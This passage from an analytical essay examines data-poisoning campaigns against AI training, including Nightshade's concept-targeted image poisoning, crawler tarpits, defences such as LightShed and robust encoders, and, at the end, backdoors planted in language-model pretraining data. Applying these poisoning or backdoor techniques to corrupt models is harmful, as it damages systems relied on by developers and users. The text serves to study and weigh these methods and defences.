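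Walsh and Sirer collected votes from about 1,200 Credence users over nine months and tested how well the program would have handled typical searches. It would have identified 246 of 328 decoys, or 75%, including every decoy shared by at least three users. Nobody had voted on the ones it missed. Of 123 people who had both shared a file and voted on it, 72% were sharing at least one file they had voted against. Programs that treated sharing as a sign of approval were therefore relying on poor evidence.

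Credence had few users compared with Gnutella as a whole, and in *Winnowing* (2009), Shin, Reeves and colleagues wrote that no reputation technique had been notably successful in practice. The likely reasons they gave include that newcomers have no track record and that a saboteur can create many false identities. In the summer of 2008, they found that 27% to 35% of the index entries on Kad, another large network, were bogus.

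BitTorrent, which became the most popular system, has no search function of its own, so people found files through websites such as The Pirate Bay, which showed each publisher's username. In *Is Content Publishing in BitTorrent Altruistic or Profit-Driven?*, Cuevas, Kryczka and colleagues (2010) found that about 100 publishers supplied 67% of the content and accounted for 75% of the downloads. Many of them published files to advertise their own websites, and the researchers expected BitTorrent traffic to shrink considerably if these publishers lost interest.

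Users had come to trust a few publishers, but fakes still circulated. Cuevas and colleagues attribute 30% of the content and 25% of the downloads to anti-piracy agencies and malware distributors, who used hacked accounts or new ones with random names. The index sites did not keep these publishers out, but IMDEA Networks' *25% of files downloaded from The Pirate Bay are fakes* notes that few users passed the fakes on, so they had to keep supplying them. Designers of provenance systems for training data also have to decide whose claims about a file's origin to trust.

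### Whether the decoys deterred anyone

The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Under the radar, the RIAA fights back* (2005) called decoys one of the most effective deterrents to downloading and quoted a user who had given up Kazaa. But users could leave Kazaa without giving up file sharing. The Los Angeles Times reports that eDonkey grew at Kazaa's expense because it was free of decoys. Overpeer found a way to attack eDonkey in early 2004, after about three months, but its fakes were never as effective there.

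Overall, file sharing kept growing. *Record Labels Turn Piracy* (2006) cites figures from BigChampagne, a company that tracked the networks, showing that an average of nine million people were logged on at any time in September 2006, up from 6.8 million two years earlier. The decoys didn't stop file sharing, but it might have grown faster without them.

Lawsuits against file sharers make it harder to tell what effect the decoys had. The recording industry's international body, IFPI (2005), counted more than 7,000 legal actions in North America and Europe in 2004. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Grokster P2P Update* (2006) reports that a US appeals court upheld damages of $22,500 against a single KaZaA user. Liang, Kumar and colleagues mention estimates that suing users had reduced illicit sharing by 20%, but give no source for them.

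Legal music services were also growing. According to market research in a filing by the RIAA, the US record industry's association, the share of file sharers who had also bought a song from a legal service rose from 4% to 12% between early 2004 and early 2005. Decoys may have led some of these people to buy songs, but so may the lawsuits or the convenience of the new services. National totals don't show how much each contributed.

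Comparing individual songs wouldn't settle the matter either. Labels protected the songs people most wanted, and the decoys added to the number of copies, so the most polluted songs would appear to be the most widely shared. The labels could have settled it by protecting a random selection of new releases and comparing their sales with those of the rest, but none of the measurement studies had data from such an experiment.

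The evidence is clearer for the companies that made the software. eDonkey's developers responded to decoys by improving their program. They agreed to filter out illegal files only after the RIAA sent a legal demand in September 2005, three months after the Supreme Court ruled that companies could be liable for encouraging infringement. Even legal pressure did little to reduce file sharing. The digital rights group EFF (2008) observed that the industry won most of its lawsuits, but users moved to new networks.

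Overpeer closed in December 2005. Its parent company, Loudeye (2005), said it was cutting costs and concentrating on digital distribution. Technology Liberation Front's *Competing with Free* (2005) attributed the closure to new rating systems that had made decoys less effective. The Register's *Loudeye drops P2P protection baton* (2005) suggested that content hashes had exposed the fakes and that record labels were buying less protection. The closure doesn't prove that decoys had failed, and MediaDefender was still in business in 2007. MediaDefender's clients were paying to delay free downloads, which could be worth the fee for a new release even if everyone who wanted a free copy eventually got one.

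### Where the comparison with AI training fails

Poisoned data can do far more harm to a developer than a decoy file does to a listener, who loses a few minutes and can download another copy. The developer may not discover the poison until after training, and would then have to find the responsible documents in an enormous corpus and perhaps retrain the model. Ratings and votes are also less useful to a developer, because they depend on somebody having tried each file, and nobody can test each document's effect on a model separately.

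But developers have far better ways to screen data than file sharers did. A developer loses little by discarding a suspicious page, whereas a file sharer wants a particular song and doesn't get it if a filter wrongly rejects it. Developers can also search their whole corpus for patterns like the one that exposed the decoy firms. File-sharing programs promoted whatever had the most copies, but curation removes near-copies, so a saboteur has to produce varied poison.

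Developers would find a blocklist harder to compile, however. The decoy firms operated from a few hundred addresses and offered little that anyone wanted. Website owners who poison crawlers are scattered across the web, and their sites also contain genuine pages that developers want.

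## Nightshade and the demand that developers license art

Nightshade is a free program that alters pictures so that an image generator learns something false if it trains on them. Artists run it on their work before posting it online. A University of Chicago team led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao announced it in October 2023 and released it in January 2024. The Week's *Nightshade* reports that people downloaded it more than 250,000 times in the first five days. The article also quotes the program's creator, who compares it to putting hot sauce in your lunch so nobody steals it from the office fridge.

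The Nightshade team says it wants to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", not break models, so that licensing pictures from their creators becomes a viable alternative (MediaNama, 2024). Developers could also avoid the poison by respecting opt-out lists and do-not-scrape notices, which the team says developers have ignored without consequences. On a University of Chicago podcast, Zhao said he wanted to give copyright "a little bit of teeth". In Schelling's terms, the strategy is coercion rather than brute force, and mostly compellence, since developers were already training on artists' work.

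The same team had already built Glaze, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023. Glaze protects an artist's style from being copied by anyone who gives an existing image generator extra training on a few of her pictures. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) explain in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* that Glaze first picks the style of an artist whose work is in the public domain, neither too close to hers nor too far from it. It then shifts her picture towards that style through changes that software registers but people barely see. A generator trained on the altered pictures imitates her poorly.

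An artist who uses Glaze benefits even if no other artist uses it. Nightshade damages what a model has learned about a common subject, such as dogs, and the harm reaches everyone who uses the model. Nightshade does little for the artist herself unless developers leave her pictures out of their training data or start paying for them.

### How a few pictures can spoil a prompt

Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed to poison nearly 20% of the training data, which would mean hundreds of millions of pictures for a generator trained on billions of captioned ones. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that a saboteur needs far fewer if she attacks one concept at a time. A training set of billions may contain only thousands of pictures of a particular concept, so a hundred poisoned pictures of dogs can greatly affect what the model learns about dogs.

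Shawn Shan, the project's lead student, told Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that a crude way to poison training data is to post a picture of a cat labeled "a picture of a dog". Software can easily spot the mismatch. Nightshade instead starts with a real picture of a dog and a correct caption. It generates a picture of something unrelated, such as a cat, then makes small changes to the dog picture until an image generator's software represents it much as it would the cat. People still see a dog, but a model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for dogs.

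Shan and colleagues found that fewer than 100 of these pictures could corrupt the response to a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from Stability AI. They gave the finished model further training on about 100,000 pictures, so 100 poisoned ones made up roughly 0.1% of the new material. Repeating the model's original training would have been very expensive. A developer that trains a new model on billions of pictures would dilute the poison much more, unless many artists had altered pictures of the same subject.

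The damage also spreads to related words. MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* reports that poison aimed at "dog" also affected "puppy", "husky" and "wolf", and that poison aimed at "fantasy art" affected "dragon". When Shan and colleagues attacked many concepts at once, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything. Nightshade can therefore degrade a model's output in general, but only if artists collectively poison a wide range of subjects.

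Zhao has given different estimates of how many pictures it would take to harm a commercial model. In Axios' *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images*, he says fewer than a few hundred could severely damage a new version of DALL-E, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. According to MIT Technology Review, he said attackers would need thousands to do real damage to larger, more powerful models. Both numbers refer to pictures that a developer trains on. Artists would have to post many more, because crawlers miss some and curation discards others.

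Shan and colleagues also tested Nightshade against the defences they thought a developer might use in 2023:

- **Removing pictures the model finds unusually hard to learn.** This caught some of the poison but left enough to corrupt the prompt.
- **Watching for a sudden rise in pictures of one concept.** The mix of subjects on the web changes all the time, so a rise is weak evidence of an attack.
- **Checking that each picture matches its caption.** This worked well against mislabelled pictures but much less well against Nightshade, whose captions are true.
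- **Throwing away the captions and having software write new ones.** The new captions often named the same concept, so the poison still worked.

None of these defences was designed specifically for Nightshade, so the results are weak evidence of how it would fare against one that was.

### The argument that poison would make developers comply

In section 8 of their paper, Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade could protect copyright. They start from an imbalance of power between copyright owners and AI developers. An artist can add her name to an opt-out list or put up a notice, but developers don't have to comply, and she usually can't tell whether they have. A film studio, a games company and an independent artist could all use Nightshade, and several owners could coordinate to poison a concept they share, such as "mermaid". Shan and colleagues give four reasons why this might work.

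The first is potency, which matters because artists don't know which sites a developer will crawl, or when. If a small number of poisoned pictures is enough, artists can post altered work widely and still do damage even if developers collect only a little of it. This is a good answer to the problem that most poison never reaches a training set, but it assumes that artists target the same concepts. A thousand altered pictures of a thousand different subjects give a developer only about one bad picture per subject.

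Next, they argue that a developer can't easily repair a poisoned model. Methods for making a model forget particular examples, known as machine unlearning, don't scale to generators of this size, so the developer may have to go back to an older version. Zhao made the same point to Axios, adding that this would make new models harder to build. Going back would hurt a company whose competitors keep improving their products. But the loss is limited, because the old model still works, and developers normally save copies of a model during training and can restart from one.

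Their third argument is that filtering costs too much. A developer would have to check hundreds of millions of pictures and keep updating the filter as new variants of the poison appeared. How much this matters depends on how long each check takes. At one second per picture, checking 500 million pictures would take about 139,000 processor-hours, close to the 150,000 hours that Stability AI reported for training the first Stable Diffusion. At a hundredth of a second, it would take about 1,400 hours, which would be negligible for a large developer.

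Finally, they argue that Nightshade would still be useful if developers learned to detect it. A developer that recognises an altered picture will presumably leave it out of the training data, so the alteration acts as a do-not-train mark that developers have a selfish reason to obey. Shan told Keegan that "we also win in those cases", because the company has removed pictures that the artists didn't want it to use.

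That last argument is a problem for the demand for licences. As with the website owner who announces her poison, an artist who wants to be left alone gets what she wants, but one who wants a fee has almost no bargaining power.

Nightshade does better on assurance, at least for licences. The altered file harms a licensed developer as much as a scraper, but the artist can keep the original and give it to anyone who pays. A developer that trains only on licensed originals has little to fear from Nightshade, so complying brings q0 in the decision model close to zero.

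The assurance is weaker for a developer that scrapes the web but honours opt-outs. Many artists post on social networks and portfolio sites where they can't set the rules for crawlers, and other people copy the artists' pictures to sites that carry no opt-out notice. A developer could therefore respect every notice it finds and still collect altered pictures.

### Detecting, cleaning and ignoring the alteration

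The do-not-train argument depends on what a developer does after detecting an altered picture. A developer that can cheaply restore the picture doesn't have to leave it out of the training data. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a program that both detects and restores altered pictures. It flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and none of the clean ones, and removed the alteration from the pictures it caught.

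LightShed uses a neural network to pick out the alteration and ignore what the picture shows. If the network finds the characteristic pattern, the program subtracts it from the picture. Martin and colleagues concluded that such patterns are so easy to find because Glaze and Nightshade make regular changes that follow the content of the picture, rather than spreading something like random noise across it. The pattern becomes easier to detect when an artist applies both tools, a practice the Chicago team encouraged by planning to combine them.

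Foerster and colleagues learned what the alterations look like by running the publicly available tools to make as many examples as they needed. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the same disclosure problem for cyberattacks, and Nightshade can hardly avoid it. The threat depends on thousands of artists taking part, so the Chicago team has to give the program to anyone who asks, including people who want to defeat it. The team had also told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the work in advance.

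Some poison would still get past a filter as good as LightShed. If artists had posted a million altered pictures, it would miss about 200 at the reported rate. That would be enough to corrupt a prompt in the Stable Diffusion XL experiment if all 200 showed the same thing, but artists draw far too many subjects for that to be likely. And because LightShed flagged no clean pictures in the test, a developer wouldn't have to throw out useful data.

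Foerster told the University of Cambridge that even artists who use Nightshade risk having their work used for training without their consent. The university presents LightShed as a call for better defences. According to the project page, the LightShed team shares its code only on request and only for research, but a large developer could probably build its own version from the published description.

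Another defence works without detecting poisoned pictures. Many generators first compress a picture into a compact code, and Nightshade works by distorting that code. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, retrained Stable Diffusion's compressor on 100,000 pictures with deliberately harmful alterations, so that an altered picture would get nearly the same code as the original. They then trained a generator on 10,000 pictures, including various amounts of Nightshade poison. With the standard compressor, even a low poison rate corrupted what the generator drew for the targeted prompt. With the retrained compressor, the generator still drew cakes as cakes when the poison was meant to turn them into cars, even when the alterations were visible to people.

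Lee and colleagues agree with the Chicago team that cleaning every picture in a huge collection would be very expensive. Their method avoids that expense, because a developer changes the compressor once and then trains as usual. The method didn't make the generator's ordinary pictures worse. It is a more serious problem for the do-not-train argument than LightShed, because the developer trains on all the pictures without ever finding out which ones carry the mark.

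Removal has also become easier for people with no special skills. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary image-editing models on removing six kinds of protection from pictures, without adapting the method to any of them. More capable models generally did better.

Their tests of style protection used Mist, a tool with a similar purpose to Glaze, rather than Nightshade. In one test, they trained a generator on 19 Van Gogh paintings that Mist had altered, and a classifier put Van Gogh in its top three guesses for only 1.3% of the generator's pictures. When an editing model called FLUX cleaned the paintings before training, the figure was 74.6%, compared with 48.2% for a method that other researchers had designed to remove such protection. The imitation was still far from perfect, since Van Gogh was the classifier's first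 guess only 4.1% of the time.

Running a large editing model on every picture in a collection of billions would cost far more than running a simple detector. This kind of cleaning therefore makes most sense for someone who wants to copy one artist and has a few dozen of her pictures, which is the threat Glaze addresses. Pleimling and colleagues' results count against Glaze, but they are weaker evidence about whether a big developer would bother to clean Nightshade pictures.

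The do-not-train argument may hold for a developer that uses a detector and has more pictures than it needs, because it gains very little by restoring any one of them. The argument fails if restoring a picture takes almost no effort, or if the developer's training method works despite the alteration. The developer doesn't have to ask what the artist wants in any of these cases. An ordinary notice states her wishes more clearly, and Nightshade improves on it only while training on the altered picture would harm the model.

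The Chicago team replies that Nightshade is a deterrent and that they never presented it as future-proof. This is fair but incomplete. Zhao told Axios from the start that he expected a game of cat and mouse with developers, and a deterrent can be worthwhile even if it only raises their costs for a few years. But developers have the advantage because, as Pleimling and colleagues point out, the defender has only one chance to protect a picture. The team can release a stronger version of Nightshade, but it won't change the copies that crawlers have already stored, and a developer can wait for a better cleaning method before using them.

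### Whether developers changed course

Developers have said very little about Nightshade. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not answer when MIT Technology Review asked them in 2023 how they might respond. OpenAI replied to a later article in the same magazine. Its spokesperson said the company kept trying to strengthen its systems against "this type of abuse", but didn't discuss data poisoning directly.

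OpenAI's use of the word "abuse" for Glaze and Nightshade isn't evidence that the tools work, though 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* took it as a sign that they do. A company could say the same about an attack that had cost it millions, one that its filters stopped, or one that it had never encountered. If anything, the statement suggests that OpenAI planned to resist poison rather than change what it collected.

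There is no publicly documented case of Nightshade spoiling a commercial model. According to the LightShed project page, Glaze and Nightshade have together been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, but we can't tell from this how many people used Nightshade, how many altered pictures they posted, or whether any developer trained on them. Researchers could get a better idea of how common these pictures are by running a detector over a recent public collection of images.

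Developers have licensed more art and media since 2023, but Nightshade may not deserve credit for the increase, because some of them were doing so before the Nightshade paper came out. Adobe launched its Firefly generator in March 2023 and advertised that it was trained on licensed and public-domain pictures. On 25 September 2023, about a month before the paper, the photo agency Getty Images and the chip company Nvidia announced a generator trained only on Getty's library, according to Axios. OpenAI also began to let artists opt their pictures out of training for future image generators that September.

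Copyright suits are a better explanation for much of this. In January 2023 a group of artists sued Stability AI and Midjourney, and Getty began its own case against Stability AI. Before Nightshade was available to download, Shan himself told Keegan that companies had become much more careful because of lawsuits and similar concerns. He gave the example of OpenAI's new image generator, which refused to imitate recent artists.

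The lawsuits and settlements of 2025 involved much larger sums. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In October, Universal Music settled its suit against Udio, a music generator, and the two companies announced a licensed service. Warner Music made similar agreements with Udio and its competitor Suno in November. Nightshade works only on pictures, so it can't explain the deals in books and music. If lawsuits could produce licences there, they could do so for pictures too.

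The evidence for lawsuits is stronger in some cases than in others. The judge in the authors' case had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so Anthropic was paying for how it got its copies, not for training on them. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected most of Getty's case against Stability AI, after Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any had happened in Britain. Developers also have commercial reasons to buy licences. Licensing gets them high-quality files with accurate descriptions, and lets them promise business customers that the pictures they generate won't get them sued.

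Most of the large licensing deals are also with companies that own big catalogues and can afford to sue. In December 2025, for example, Disney announced that it would license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for its video generator. Six months earlier, Disney and Universal had sued the image-generation company Midjourney for copyright infringement. Independent artists, the people most likely to use Nightshade, have not received comparable deals. If their poison were forcing developers to negotiate, at least some of the money would probably go to them.

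Nightshade could still have encouraged licensing indirectly. A developer worried about poisoned pictures on the open web might prefer to buy from an agency that can vouch for its files. The agency would then get the fee, and the artists whose threat had raised the value of clean pictures would get nothing. This is plausible, but no developer has given fear of poisoning as a reason for buying a licence.

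Developers also didn't stop imitating artists. In March 2025, more than a year after Nightshade's release, OpenAI launched an image generator in ChatGPT that could reproduce the look of films by the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. According to the University of Cambridge, OpenAI announced safeguards against imitating living artists after a wide public discussion of copyright. These safeguards restrict what users can ask for but don't give artists control over which pictures the company trains on.

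The public evidence is not enough to isolate any effect of Nightshade on licensing or on respect for opt-outs. Nightshade appeared when the lawsuits were already under way, and developers don't publish enough about their training data to compare their conduct before and after, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Internal documents could settle the question if they showed staff citing the risk of poisoning when they decided to exclude a site or pay for a catalogue. The copyright suits may yet make some such documents public.

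## Crawler traps and bad data served to those who ignore the rules

Unlike an artist who posts an altered picture, a website owner can choose to serve bad data to crawlers that break her rules. Owners usually put those rules in robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. The file can set rules for a single crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, or set a minimum wait between requests.

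The robots.txt format dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force made it a formal standard in 2022, but compliance is still voluntary. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposed protocol for consent and payment, explains that the file contains instructions for conforming crawlers, but nothing on the server enforces them. Many site owners use it anyway. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by the scraping company Zyte, found that 12.7% of top sites banned AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% banned all bots.

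In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested how well the file works by studying 130 self-identified bots on 36 websites run by their university. On one busy site they posted three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each. The bots complied less as the rules got stricter. Crawlers that collect data for search-engine optimisation complied best, search engines' own crawlers were among the worst, and AI data scrapers fell in between. Some apparent violations came from bots posing as better-behaved ones.

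Kim and colleagues also describe a smaller study of seven AI bots. The operators of six had promised that their bots would respect robots.txt, and the bots did. ByteDance had made no such promise for the seventh, Bytespider, which ignored the file. So robots.txt can work well for companies that have decided to obey it, but it gives other companies no reason to comply.

### Nepenthes, Iocaine and AI Labyrinth

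Nepenthes, released in January 2025, was its anonymous developer's attempt to give robots.txt "teeth". He started work after Facebook's crawler made more than 30 million requests to his site, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* (2025). A crawler that enters Nepenthes finds generated pages that link only to more generated pages, and the software sends each one slowly. A Markov generator writes the text by picking each word based on what followed similar words in a sample, so the text makes sense for a few words at a time but not as a whole.

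Nepenthes is designed mainly to waste a crawler's time and its owner's money, and spoiling training data is a secondary aim. Gergely Nagy, a software developer who quickly built his own version after seeing Nepenthes, cared more about spoiling the data. His program, Iocaine, stands in front of a website and sends an endless maze of garbage to visitors that it recognises as crawlers. But Zhang and colleagues found that its pages contain only strings of words, titles, metadata and links, with no article text, and that curation removes nearly all of these pages. In practice, then, Iocaine also mostly wastes crawlers' resources.

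When Cloudflare launched AI Labyrinth in March 2025, it also aimed to identify crawlers. When its systems detect possible unauthorised crawling, they add links, invisible to people, to a series of AI-generated pages. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that no person would follow four such links in a row, so any visitor that does is very likely a bot. Cloudflare records that visitor's details and uses them to protect other customers.

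Cloudflare said it did not want to spread misinformation, so AI Labyrinth's pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site they appear on. An AI model can still make mistakes, and a news report quoted in *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2025) said this approach had not been proven to prevent misinformation. Even an accurate page about biology is misleading if a corpus attributes it to a furniture shop. But a model trained on that page would learn something true, so AI Labyrinth is a very mild form of data sabotage.

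### Why traps come closest to a proper deterrent

A trap behind a forbidden link is an automatic threat with a clear demand, which a crawler can read in robots.txt before it requests anything else. The site owner can punish violators without knowing who sent them, and crawlers that obey are unaffected. Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* documentation states that bots that respect no-crawl instructions "will safely ignore this honeypot".

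Bad data may also deter crawlers better than a plain block. Nick Sullivan, a former head of research at Cloudflare, makes this argument for Venom, an experimental toolkit that sends misleading content to crawlers it identifies. *Fighting Fire with Venom* (Sullivan, 2025) points out that a block doesn't make crawling less attractive, because a blocked crawler loses only one request and may as well try every forbidden page and come back in disguise. Trying those pages is riskier if their content might damage a model.

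Sullivan reports that models trained on deliberately poisoned content performed worse. But a real developer's filters remove most of the nonsense served by crawler traps such as Nepenthes or Iocaine, so the main penalty is wasted crawling.

Trapping crawlers also conflicts with deterring them, because a developer can't be deterred from crawling a particular site by a trap it doesn't know about. Cloudflare wants crawlers not to notice its AI Labyrinth maze, which it built partly because blocking a crawler alerts the operator, who then changes tactics. The makers of Nepenthes and similar tools also discourage site owners from announcing that they use them, according to Ars Technica.

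Hidden traps could still deter developers in general, much as hidden speed cameras can slow drivers on every road once they know some exist. A developer that knew where the traps were could avoid those sites and ignore robots.txt everywhere else. But if any forbidden page might lead to a maze, the only safe policy is to obey the file everywhere. This works only if the expected loss from falling into a maze exceeds the value of the forbidden pages.

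### Who ends up in the maze

Whether a trap spares compliant crawlers depends on how its owner sets it up. Zhang and colleagues found that the maze run by Nepenthes' own developer had a robots.txt that put only the download folders off limits, so the maze also trapped crawlers that obeyed the file. Common Crawl's crawler stored hundreds of the maze's pages. Other owners may be more careful.

These traps can also catch search engine crawlers. Nepenthes' developer boasted that two million lines of his access logs showed it had caught Google's crawler. Google uses that crawler for its search engine, so trapping it may remove a site's real pages from search results. AI Labyrinth reduces this risk by letting verified crawlers browse normally and marking its pages so that search engines don't index them.

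Archives have less protection. As *terms.txt* notes, robots.txt can't distinguish a commercial training crawler from one that works for an archive or a researcher, so publishers who react to the first often shut out the others too. If an owner then adds a trap for forbidden visitors, it also targets archives that she may never have meant to exclude.

Traps also miss some of the crawlers they were built for, because those crawlers disguise themselves. In August 2025 Cloudflare documented that Perplexity, an AI search company, was using undeclared identities and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had banned its declared crawler. Marcus Butler, who wrote a similar tool called Quixotic, said in a comment on Schneier's article that blocked bots switch to the name of an ordinary browser and that many send only one or two requests from each address.

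A trap that recognises crawlers by name misses these visitors. A trap behind a forbidden link can still catch them, since they have to follow links to find pages, but identifying an address helps little if the crawler never uses it again. Butler concluded that traffic to a single server reveals too little to tell bots from people, and that a company like Cloudflare can do better because it sees traffic across many sites.

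Developers can also outsource their crawling. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) describes services such as Firecrawl and Apify, which sell their ability to defeat anti-bot tools. TollBit sells a system for charging bots, so it has an interest in the problem. If one of these services falls into a trap, it bears the penalty for breaking the rule, as it should. But the developer is affected only if the service raises its prices or delivers obviously bad data. A service with many customers can spread the cost among them so that none of them notices.

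AI developers use a similar kind of sabotage to protect their own models from distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training another one on its answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the model favour words that were already likely but that, according to an estimate made with a smaller stand-in model, would make a copy worse. In tests, models trained on the altered reasoning learned less from it, while the original stayed nearly as accurate unless the researchers applied the method too strongly. This sabotage is even harder to target than a website's, because the owner can't tell a copier from a customer, so everyone gets the altered text. That matters less than it would for a website, since customers who only read the answers lose little and most of the harm falls on those who train on them.

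### What a trap can cost a crawler

Zhang and colleagues measured how long a maze can occupy a crawler. They ran a crawler on a local copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site built from real web text, with matching page sizes and numbers of links per page. The crawl of the ordinary site ended by itself after 395 requests. On the Iocaine site, each request added an average of 4.37 new addresses, so the list of pages to visit grew faster than the crawler could work through it. When the crawler reached the researchers' cap of 1,500 requests, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit.

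The cap stopped the crawl of the endless maze after 1,105 more requests than the ordinary site needed. If each page were 100 kilobytes, the crawler would waste about 110 megabytes of downloads, which is trivial for a company that crawls billions of pages. Slow responses add little to this waste if the crawler gives up on slow pages and visits other sites while it waits.

A cap doesn't help a crawler reach the pages that the owner wanted to protect, however. According to the Nepenthes documentation, the trap's links crowd out a site's valid addresses, so a crawler is unlikely to reach the real content. If the crawler uses up its allowance in the maze, the owner's pages are protected, but the developer loses so little that it has almost no reason to obey robots.txt elsewhere.

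A low cap would make developers miss part of any genuine site with millions of pages. But a developer can set high caps for sites it knows and low caps for the rest, or stop crawling a site when the text turns into nonsense. Nepenthes' developer told Ars Technica in January 2025 that his maze could trap every major crawler except OpenAI's. OpenAI said that it was aware of efforts to disrupt crawlers and designed its systems to be resilient. Nathan VanHoudnos, a security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that crawlers are relatively cheap, so companies may not make defending them a priority.

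The host also has to pay for the maze. The developer of Nepenthes compared its running cost to that of a small virtual machine on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer. Nagy said that feeding Iocaine to crawlers cost about as much as serving his real site. Butler's tool and AI Labyrinth save computing power by preparing their pages in advance. Even so, a small monthly bill may matter more to a hobbyist than a much bigger one does to a large company.

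A trap can save its host money if it keeps crawlers away from pages that cost more to serve. Nagy reported that Iocaine immediately got rid of about 94% of the bot traffic to his site. If so, it was well worth running. But the speed of the change suggests that the software diverted the bots, not that several companies noticed the trap and decided to respect his wishes.

### Whether crawlers have become more obedient

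TollBit's measurements show crawlers obeying robots.txt less often after early 2025. If traps deterred developers on a large scale, compliance should have risen. The late 2025 figure comes from Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, and the 2026 figure, which uses a different measure, comes from PPC Land (2026).

| Period | What TollBit measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 3.3% |
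| April–June 2025 | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 13.26% |
| October–December 2025 | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 30% |
| January–June 2026 | Identified AI page fetchers in Europe that reached forbidden pages | About 15% |

The last row covers only European sites and only page fetchers, the bots that load a page when a chatbot user asks a question, so it doesn't show that compliance recovered. The first three rows are comparable, but they may exaggerate how much crawlers' behaviour changed. Publishers were adding bans throughout this period, so a crawler that behaved exactly as before would have broken more of them each quarter.

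Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls on TollBit's network fell by about 15%, while live fetches for chatbot users rose by about 33%. TollBit counts any request for a page that robots.txt forbids as a bypass, but OpenAI, Google and Perplexity hold that robots.txt may not apply when a person has asked for the page. In December 2025, OpenAI dropped its promise that ChatGPT's page fetcher would comply. In the fourth quarter, 42% of that bot's requests reached pages on sites that had banned it, the highest share of any bot. Much of the rise in bypasses therefore comes from chatbots looking things up, which doesn't add anything to training data.

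Disguised crawlers skew the figures in the other direction, because TollBit can't count an AI bot that looks like a person using Chrome. TollBit thinks publishers' controls are one reason developers have turned to automated browsers. If so, stricter enforcement could lead the worst offenders to disguise their crawlers, which would make the bots TollBit still counts look more compliant.

None of these figures can isolate the effect of traps, because nobody knows how many sites use Nepenthes or Iocaine, and blocking became common at the same time. TollBit found that responses blocking or redirecting AI bots rose by 336% in the year to mid-2025. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking training crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Cloudflare could test the traps by turning AI Labyrinth on for a random selection of sites that wanted it, then checking whether the same companies' crawlers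 broke fewer rules there and on other sites.

Blocking works whether or not it changes anyone's mind, because a blocked crawler doesn't get the page. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, call Cloudflare's tools far more effective than voluntary standards and say the resulting scarcity gave publishers bargaining power. As evidence, they cite more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. But according to TollBit, OpenAI alone had almost 40 by about August 2025, only weeks after Cloudflare changed its default, so most of the deals must have had other causes.

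Blocking can hurt publishers too. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton that found news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of banning AI crawlers in robots.txt.

Pay-per-crawl schemes let a blocked developer comply by paying instead of staying away. Cloudflare's version, launched as a private trial in July 2025, sent crawlers a "Payment Required" message, and their owners could pay or leave. A year later Cloudflare moved towards paying publishers when an AI answer used their work. TollBit reported that visits to its own paywall rose by about 360% in one quarter of 2025. That figure counts demands for payment rather than payments made, so it shows that publishers were asking for money more often but is no evidence that developers had become more willing to pay.

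The clearest sign of a threat changing developers' conduct comes from a 2026 dispute over blocking. Google, Apple and Microsoft each used one crawler for both search and training, so a site owner who blocked a company's crawler would disappear from that company's search results. In July, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September Cloudflare would block these crawlers for every customer who had chosen to block training, unless the customer opted out. They wanted companies to use a separate crawler for each purpose. They called the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth".

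On the day of the deadline, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a compromise with all three companies, a shared approach that lets a site refuse training and stay in search. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honoured such refusals and that Microsoft's support for them in robots.txt was still to come. The timing suggests that the threat mattered, but the concession was modest because Google already let sites refuse training through a separate entry in robots.txt, and the combined crawlers remained in use.

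Cloudflare threatened to withhold pages rather than corrupt them. It set a deadline, which Schelling thought compellence (using a threat to make someone act) required, and it could lift the block once the others agreed. Site owners who run their own traps without coordinating can't make such an offer.

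## The 250-document experiment and how much poison is needed

A crawler trap does most of its harm before training starts. To damage the model itself, a saboteur has to get poisoned documents into the training corpus. The number she needs determines whether one angry website owner can be a threat or only a large movement can. Researchers used to express the amount as a percentage. In 2024, a team led by Yiming Zhang planted backdoors in language models by poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining data. If the damage depends on the percentage, large models are fairly safe, because developers train them on more text. A tenth of a percent of 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) is 10 billion tokens, as much text as tens of thousands of novels.

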